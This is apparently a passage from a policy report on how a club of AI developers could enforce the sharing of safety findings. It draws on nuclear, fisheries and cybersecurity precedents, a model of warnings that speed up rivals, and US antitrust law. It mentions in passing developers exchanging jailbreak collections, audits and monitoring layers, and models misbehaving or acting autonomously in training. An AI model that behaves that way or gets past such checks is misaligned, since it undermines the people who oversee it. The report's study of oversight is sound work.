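The Three Mile Island accident complicates Trout's proposal, because it happened even though the plant's operators had liability insurance from a specialist company that inspected plants. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors. He may be right, but after the accident the NRC also became stricter and INPO was founded, so NEIL's record doesn't isolate the effect of mutual insurance.

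The small number of AI developers creates a further problem. If five of them each paid a premium of 10 percent on $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year, half the cost of one full claim. It would need reserves or other insurers behind it, and losing its largest member's premiums would seriously weaken it. Cancelling that member's cover would also stop the member from operating legally. The penalty is so heavy that the other members might never use it, or might be tempted to use it against a competitor. A threat to raise the member's premium would be more believable.

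### Russia and the fish of the Barents Sea

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, or ICES, advises governments on how much fish their fleets can safely catch. It had 20 member countries around the North Atlantic when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The members voted to suspend all Russian delegates and experts from 30 March.

In the statement quoted by World Fishing, ICES argued that its advice requires "broad participation of essential experts" and that the war was undermining this. Suspending Russia reduced participation further. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but ICES announced no end date and no specific conditions for Russia's return. Its executive committee would recommend a reversal "when appropriate."

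Most of the organisation's work could continue without Russia. The exception was in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, where the two countries jointly manage the main fish stocks and share data collection. According to ICES's *Arctic Fisheries Working Group (AFWG; outputs from 2022 meeting)*, the suspension made it impossible for ICES to assess or give advice on cod, haddock, Greenland halibut and one species of redfish there.

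Norway still needed to know how much its boats could catch, so Norwegian and Russian scientists formed their own working group. It assessed the stocks and advised the commission through which the two countries set quotas. Norway thus kept access to the Russian data that ICES had lost, but the assessments were no longer reviewed by scientists from other countries, as they had been under the ICES process.

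Farrell and Maskin worried about this kind of separate deal. The member that the punishment would have hurt most made its own arrangement with the offender, and the offender kept the exchange it valued. The deal probably did more good than harm, because without it two countries might have set catches for shared stocks using only half the evidence. A safety club might likewise want to let members exchange urgent warnings directly with a suspended developer, and accept that this weakens the penalty.

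More than a year into the suspension, Russia's fisheries chief threatened to pull the country out of ICES for good, according to SeafoodSource's *Russia threatens to pull out of ICES permanently*. The State Duma International Affairs Committee's *The Foreign Affairs Committee supported Russia’s withdrawal from the International Council* gives the Russian view that the suspension broke the organisation's founding convention. Rather than wait to be readmitted, Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 2024, and its membership ended a year later.

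ICES (2025) announced that its 19 remaining members would continue and that all the terms of the suspension would stay in force. In 2026, Russia is therefore outside the organisation and still suspended. Even if the members lifted the suspension on the ICES executive committee's recommendation, Russia would have to rejoin before the old arrangement could be restored.

### Huawei and the law that made the decision

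The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) brings together people who handle cyberattacks at companies and government agencies around the world. They share information about attacks and weaknesses so that they can limit the damage quickly. In September 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment.

FIRST suspended Huawei because of American export law. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on its Entity List. Miller & Chevalier's *U.S. Adds Huawei and Its Affiliates to the Entity List* explains that this barred companies from supplying them with items covered by American export rules, including some kinds of technology. According to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, FIRST told members it had acted on legal advice after the rules changed again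 in August.

FIRST did not want Huawei suspended. TechNode (2019) reports that FIRST called for security incident responders to be allowed to cooperate, and warns that the suspension could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk. Other members could find flaws in Huawei's equipment, but only Huawei could repair its products properly. Likewise, only an AI developer can properly fix its own model, so a club that cuts one off may lose the quickest way to get a dangerous flaw fixed.

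The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, faced the same law. The IETF's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) told participants that the organisation behind the IETF was based in the United States and had to comply. But American export controls generally don't cover published information, and the IETF works in public. FIRST's members exchange much of their information privately, as members of a safety club would.

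The law made the suspension fully credible because the decision no longer belonged to the other members, so Huawei could not persuade them to relent. But this also meant that Huawei could not shorten its suspension by sharing more. It is unclear when, or whether, Huawei returned.

A penalty unrelated to a member's contributions can weaken that member's incentive to contribute, as a false alarm can. A club that admitted developers from rival countries would have to take this into account.

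### What the clubs did instead of expelling a member

None of the three organisations formally expelled the member it needed.

| | INPO and Philadelphia Electric | ICES and Russia | FIRST and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the penalty | Unsafe operation | Invasion of Ukraine | American export law |
| Why the member was hard to lose | Its accident would hurt all operators | It held data on shared stocks | It could fix its own products |
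| Penalty | Poor grades and pressure on executives | Suspension with no end date | Suspension |
| Outside power involved | Regulator and insurer | None needed | United States government |
| Exchange with the member | Continued | Continued with Norway, outside ICES | Cut off within FIRST |

INPO is the most useful model because it was the only club trying to change how a member handled safety. It succeeded by keeping the member in and bringing in outsiders who could penalize it without giving up anything INPO needed. ICES and FIRST show that clubs will sometimes suspend an important member, but in both cases governments were responding to a conflict much larger than the club. Their willingness to accept the loss is weak evidence of whether four companies would do the same over a missing safety report.

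These three cases were chosen because they fit the question, so they can't show how often clubs behave in these ways. A club that quietly tolerates its most important member leaves little evidence, and one that collapses early may leave no records. Much of what is known about INPO comes from people who ran it or admired it. None of the three cases involved a member caught withholding information it had promised to share, although Philadelphia Electric came close when it refused to show INPO its investigation.

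The most informative counterexample would be a club that expelled a member it believed it could not do without, and then survived. Its survival would show that the member was not strictly pivotal, and that members can overestimate how much they need one another. No clear example has turned up among information-sharing clubs. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022 and carried on with 46 members, but those members had never depended on Russia for most of what the organisation gave them.

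ICES comes closest. It lost a member that it said had played "an important role" throughout its history, and 19 countries still find it worth having. But Russia left of its own accord after the suspension, and ICES survived partly because its work divides by sea and by species, so it could stop advising on four stocks in the Barents Sea and keep advising on the rest. A safety club would be more likely to survive the loss of a major developer if it were built the same way, with separate exchanges for jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and training failures, so that if one ended, the others could continue.

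## What AI developers' agreements and competition law allow

At the end of 2026, the leading AI developers belong to several overlapping groups and are planning another. Only the Frontier Model Forum has announced a private exchange of safety findings among its members. The other groups set standards or record promises, but they could give the Forum useful tools, such as auditors or a penalty milder than expulsion.

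| Company | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | No | No | Yes |

### The Frontier Model Forum

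Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. Anyone who wanted to expel a member would therefore probably have to persuade a board on which that member has a seat.

The 2024 entry criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* mostly concern what a company has done before it joins. It must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside safety research, and have a review process that can delay a release. After joining, it must take part in workshops and other activities and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The criteria include no minimum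 number of safety findings.

The Forum's membership rules define a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A developer could be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify, so members' findings can differ greatly in value.

The sharing agreement of March 2025 is separate from these criteria. Meserole calls it a voluntary "side agreement" that all six members have joined. In principle, the members could impose a milder penalty than expulsion by suspending a company from the exchange but letting it stay in the Forum.

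The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum does not list misbehaviour during training as a separate category. Some cases would probably count as flaws, or as evidence of a model acting autonomously, which is one of the listed capabilities. But a developer that preferred to stay silent could argue that such an incident fell outside the agreement.

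In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. This is good evidence that the exchange works to some extent. But the Forum did not publish how many findings each company sent, so an outsider can't tell whether all six contributed regularly or two of them sent most of the findings.

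Members reportedly also exchanged information in 2026 about rivals copying their models through adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one without permission. Meserole warned that the copy can gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Companies have an unusually good reason to share this information, because the sender is the victim and has no failure of its own to admit. Frequent sharing about copying would therefore be weak evidence that members report their own accidents.

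### A planned authority modelled on FINRA

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea for the planned body. In July 2026 he proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release and get most of its money from the industry.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the founders' plans, as of late September, for an Authority that would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had not said what the Authority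 could do to a company that broke its rules.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, criticized the plan and accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to the dominant companies writing them. A company that the Authority expelled could make the same accusation in court.

### Why FINRA can expel a broker

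With narrow exceptions, the Securities Exchange Act requires a firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. If FINRA expels a brokerage firm, the firm therefore has to stop serving the public.

FINRA also does not depend on any one firm. It has more than 3,000 members, and if it expels one, the others lose nothing they need and may gain some customers.

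A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can reduce or cancel its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, and concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm this way before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

The planned AI body would have none of this legal backing. A developer it expelled could keep training and selling models, and would lose only the Authority's approval. That loss could still hurt the developer if insurers or large customers required approval. Approval would then work like the linked benefits discussed earlier.

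Congress could make membership compulsory, but expelling a developer would then shut down its business. A government that used the developer's models, or feared falling behind China, might never allow that. FINRA also fines and suspends its members, and those penalties would be more believable for a major AI developer.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of control: monitoring its models, having an internal team check the monitoring, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator, and having a committee of independent directors oversee the other three layers.

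The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's message to the industry as "police yourselves." The signatories said Congress might one day turn the measures into law.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

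| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish any of their work. In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the companies "will aim to" hold the directors' meeting, which is weaker than the other promises.

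According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. They did not promise to send one another safety findings, so a company could keep every promise in the Accord without sharing any findings with its rivals.

A club could still use the directors' committees by reporting a member's serious breach to them, as INPO did with the owner of Peach Bottom.

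The government may ask for more. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That gives it until about mid-February 2027. It has also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, which will cover the control of models and accountability for them.

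Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. Neither Google nor Meta signed.

The table sets out what the members of each group have made public about enforcing its rules.

| | Minimum contribution | Monitoring | Suspension and expulsion |
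|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None announced, and sharing is voluntary | None announced | None announced |
| Planned Standards Authority | Standards for reporting incidents | Certified outside auditors | Powers not announced |
| White House Accord | No promise to share findings with other signatories | Internal team, outside auditor and directors in each company | None in the published terms |
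| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None announced |

The Forum may have rules it has not published. Nonprofits with members usually have bylaws on how membership ends, and companies that exchange secrets usually sign terms on what happens after a leak. But a confidential rule can deter only those who know about it, and outsiders can't judge whether members expect it to be enforced.

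### Could outside evaluators check contributions?

Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

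These evaluators are there to assess safety, and checking contributions to a club would be a different job. An evaluator would have to know what the club required, see the company's findings, compare them with what the company had sent, and tell the other members if something was missing.

METR's access at Anthropic might be broad enough for the comparison. At OpenAI, whether access is broad enough would depend on the scope of each agreement. For example, an evaluator that studies how a model works internally might never see a report about a jailbreak.

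If the evaluator had to describe what the company had withheld, the company might redact the description, since an unshared finding is likely to be confidential. The evaluator could instead report only whether the company had shared everything the rules required. That answer would reveal no technical details, but the company would have to agree in advance not to redact it. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

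METR could in theory notice that both companies had found the same flaw and only one had reported it. METR would probably need permission from both to act on this. The evaluators also depend on the companies for access, so they might hesitate to accuse one of breaking its promises to rivals.

Even incomplete checks could deter members from withholding routine findings. In the earlier club of four equal members, catching one breach in nine was enough at δ = 0.9. An evaluator that examined a random fifth of a company's incident records would exceed that rate, if the records were complete and the club acted on what the evaluator found.

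Companies could make the records more complete by giving employees a way to add to them. Under the procedure Fried and Sabin described, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and anyone overruled in arguing for disclosure can appeal to senior leaders. An auditor could compare the flagged cases with what OpenAI sent to other developers. This would help most with incidents that several people knew about, and least with a test result that a few executives kept to themselves.

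### Findings that an expelled member could still read

OpenAI published six incidents in September 2026, so no club could withhold them from an expelled member. Expulsion takes away less information when a club's members publish more of it.

In the earlier example of a club with one major developer, M received findings worth 6 per period from the three smaller members and gave up 2 by sharing its own. If the smaller members published half of their findings whatever happened to the club, M would still receive 3 per period after expulsion without sharing anything. The lowest discount factor at which expulsion deters M would then rise from 1/3 to 2/3. If they published two thirds, M would be as well off outside the club as inside it, so the threat of expulsion would not deter it.

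The public benefits from this kind of openness, so a club should not discourage it to make expulsion more painful. It could instead offer members earlier warnings or details too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's public reports can take more than a week, so a club that passed on a warning the same day would give its members a useful head start, like the one Microsoft gave its security partners.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

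A developer that warns others about a dangerous capability also suggests that it has built a model with that capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses how this affects a developer's willingness to warn.

In the model, laboratory A has found proof of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A may also have reached an important technical milestone. The warning proves the danger is real but does not directly reveal A's progress. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, though, so A's rival, laboratory B, can infer that A is probably ahead. B then decides whether to speed up its own research. Speeding up is more valuable to B if A is ahead, but the confirmed danger also makes it riskier.

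A gains *R* from warning, because others can prevent an accident and perhaps because someone rewards it for reporting. It pays a cost *k* to check and prepare the warning. If B speeds up, A loses *K*, and this loss is larger if A is ahead. Writing *x* for the chance that B speeds up after a warning, A will warn if

*R* ≥ *k* + *Kx*

A laboratory that is ahead therefore stays silent more often, and B takes this into account. In Ding's numerical example, advanced laboratories make 70 percent of the dangerous findings, and B speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that A is ahead. In equilibrium, B speeds up after only some warnings. If it always did, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. If it never did, they would warn more often and B would want to speed up.

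More generally, let *q* be the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories and *u* the chance that A is ahead at which B is indifferent. If *q* is greater than *u*, the probability that B speeds up is *R*/*R*\*, up to a maximum of 1, where

*R*\* = *K*ₐ + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*ₐ − *K*ₒ)/(*q* − *u*)

*K*ₐ is the loss to an advanced laboratory and *K*ₒ is the loss to any other laboratory. In the example, *K*ₐ = 3 and *K*ₒ = 1, so *R*\* = 6.6. When *R* = 4, B speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings.

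| | Laboratory that is ahead | Laboratory that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the rival speeds up | 3 | 1 |
| Highest preparation cost at which it still warns | 2.18 | 3.39 |
| Share of dangerous findings it reports | 18% | 28% |
| Share it would report if the rival never responded | 33% | 33% |

Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but B also speeds up after a larger share of them. In the example, raising *R* from 4 to 7 increases the number of warnings by about 80 percent, and B speeds up after every one. The warnings slightly reduce the chance of an accident when *R* is 4 but increase it when *R* is 7. However, Ding proves that voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely if A's only reason to warn is to prevent a shared accident.

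In the model, when laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, without B's knowledge, the chance that B speeds up after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 percent. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. But a safety information club does not provide this kind of channel, because its warnings go to rivals. A developer that mainly fears rivals will speed up would rather tell a government agency or the makers of vulnerable software.

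Enforcement could make the problem worse. Under voluntary reporting, B discounts each warning because it knows that advanced laboratories often stay silent. If a club forced everyone to report, B would stop discounting warnings, put the chance that A is ahead at 70 percent, and always speed up. An advanced laboratory's expected loss from being chased would rise from about 1.8 to 3 per warning.

This increases the loss from contributing, especially for a leader. The earlier example assumed that M lost only 2 by sharing. If M lost another 3 to pursuit by rivals, it would net 1 per period instead of 4. At δ = 0.9, the club would have to catch 56 percent of breaches to deter M by expulsion, up from 6 percent. If M lost another 4 or more to pursuit, it would gain nothing from belonging.

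Ding's model has one sender, A, and one rival, B, who meet once, so A can't expect B to warn it in return. Members of a club might already know one another's progress, in which case a warning would reveal less. If A's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress could discourage B from investing, so a dominant developer might risk less by sharing than one only slightly ahead.

There is little direct evidence that safety warnings speed up rivals. Ding mentions that OpenAI began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a developer can react quickly to news of a competitor's progress, but the news was not a safety warning. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious software flaws, OpenAI expanded its programme for security researchers. It is not publicly known whether the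 announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

Sharing might even slow a race in some cases, because regular exchanges about dangerous capabilities would leave firms less to hide from each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

### Three court cases on expulsion by rivals

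American competition law restricts agreements among rivals, including agreements not to deal with another company. Three Supreme Court decisions show how the law applies to a club that excludes a competitor.

The first concerned the Associated Press, which in the 1940s was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that exchanged stories and could not pass them to non-members. Its board could offer easy terms of admission to a newspaper that competed with no member. A newspaper that competed with a member could face much harder terms, including a large payment and a vote of the whole membership, unless that member waived its objection.

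In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the Associated Press's rules illegally restrained competition because they let members keep out their own competitors. The rules were illegal even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still choose its members on other grounds. An AI club that admitted or expelled developers according to how much they threatened the members' business would have the same legal problem.

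In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange's power under federal law to regulate its members did not protect it from a competition claim when it acted without notice or a hearing. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to firms that belonged to the exchange. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines, refused to tell him why, and gave him no chance to respond.

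The most relevant case for expulsion is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler, which sold to outsiders at the same prices but shared its profits with members. In 1978 they expelled Pacific Stationery without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific thought it was expelled because it also ran a wholesale business. The cooperative said the reason was Pacific's failure to report a change of ownership.

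The Court rejected Pacific's argument that the expulsion was automatically illegal. It reasoned that cooperatives can save their members money and need rules to work well. An expulsion is automatically illegal only if it is the kind that nearly always harms competition. To show that, the expelled company must normally prove that the group had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Otherwise a court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make Pacific's expulsion illegal.

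### What the cases mean for an AI club

A club of AI developers could probably expel a member lawfully if it had a clear safety purpose and applied a written rule equally to all members. *Northwest* does not require a hearing, but a fair procedure would help the club show that it was not just attacking a competitor.

Expulsion deters best when the club has something its members can't do without. But the more its information matters for selling AI models, the more easily an expelled developer can argue under the legal test that the club controls something essential. Linking membership to insurance or certification increases both the deterrent and the legal risk. The club could reduce that risk by letting an expelled developer get certified some other way, but this would also weaken the penalty.

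Competition law probably makes it easier to expel a major developer than a small one. A small company could plausibly lose its customers if the leaders cut it off. The largest developer has its own research staff and an established business, so it would have more trouble proving that exclusion kept it from competing. Several smaller companies acting together may also have less market power than the member they expel.

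Even if competition law allows a club to expel a developer, the other members might not risk it. A company that wins a private competition case can recover three times its losses as well as its legal costs. Even a weak claim would be expensive to fight, and a major developer could afford to pursue it for years. The club would also have to explain its evidence in court, perhaps including the sensitive findings it was set up to protect.

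A company generally has more freedom to stop dealing with a rival when it decides alone, which helps explain why Microsoft could drop DPTech so easily. A club could use this freedom by letting each member decide, without a vote, to send less to a company that has withheld findings. But members that secretly agreed to do so would not escape the law by calling their decisions independent, and a dominant company that cut off a rival could face a separate monopolisation claim.

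### Legal protection for sharing

US competition law already leaves companies fairly free to share information about cyberattacks. In 2014, the two federal competition agencies said that properly designed exchanges of such information were unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from competition law when they exchange cyberthreat information or help one another deal with a threat.

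This protection would cover only part of what a safety information club shares. A jailbreak might count as a way to defeat a security control. A test showing that a model can help make a pathogen probably would not, and neither would many cases of misbehaviour in training. The Act also makes clear that it does not permit boycotts, so it could protect members when they exchange findings but not when they expel someone.

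Congress let the Act lapse when it was due to expire in September 2025, then revived it in November until the end of January 2026. It later extended the Act, but only to 30 September 2026. Before relying on the Act after that date, a club would need to confirm that Congress had renewed it.

Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share under competition and export law, and added that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable." This is a smaller request than an exemption, because guidance would show companies what the government is likely to challenge but would not stop a private company from suing.

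Proposals for a broader AI safety exemption could build on existing laws. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge registered research ventures by the rule of reason, and the ventures owe only actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act also covers bodies that develop standards, but they must be open and balanced and allow appeals, so an authority run by three companies might not qualify. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give them a defence against competition claims. It used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

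An exemption that covered only sharing would make it easier to contribute information but would not make it legally safer to expel a member. For that, Congress would have to protect disciplinary decisions too, probably on condition that the club gave notice and reasons and that a government agency could review the result. FINRA works under similar conditions. Without them, an exemption would give the largest developers a legal way to shut out companies like Cohere.

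### Applying the three questions to a major developer

The other members could probably detect a breach if it were a leak or a failure to attend. Whether they could detect an unreported finding depends on the share of a developer's findings that outsiders or auditors would discover, and nobody has published an estimate. The Accord's auditors have not yet reported, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have no announced duty to check contributions. The three categories in the Forum's agreement are also loose enough that members could dispute what they owe.

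An expelled developer would lose early warnings and details that its rivals don't publish, but the value of these is also unknown. A leading developer would avoid the burdens of sharing, including whatever it loses when rivals respond to its warnings. Ding's model includes that loss but doesn't measure it. The Forum's plan to share with non-members could further reduce the harm of expulsion.

Whether the others would carry out the threat depends on how much members' contributions differ in value. The next table uses the same invented values as before. A major developer's findings are worth 6 to every other member, and sharing them lowers its own payoff by 2. For a smaller member, these values are 2 and 5. The first three rows show a smaller member's net payoff, and the last shows a major developer's.

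| Club | Net payoff with everyone sharing | After losing one major developer | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major developer and three smaller members | 5 | 0, because sharing stops | 100% |
| One major developer and five smaller members | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| Three major developers and three smaller members | 17 | 11 | 35% |
| Three major developers only | 10 | 4 | 60% |

The clubs in the second and third rows have as many members as the Forum. No major developer is pivotal in either club, so the threat to expel one is more believable than in the club of four. If three members are about equally valuable, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might be, the others would lose only about a third of their gain by expelling one of the three.

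A company with weaker products could still have more useful safety findings than the company with the best model, because it has better tests or more incidents to report. Only the Forum's members know who has sent what, and even they may not know how much each company could have sent. The Forum could reduce this uncertainty without revealing secrets by publishing the number of useful findings from each member, with the names removed.
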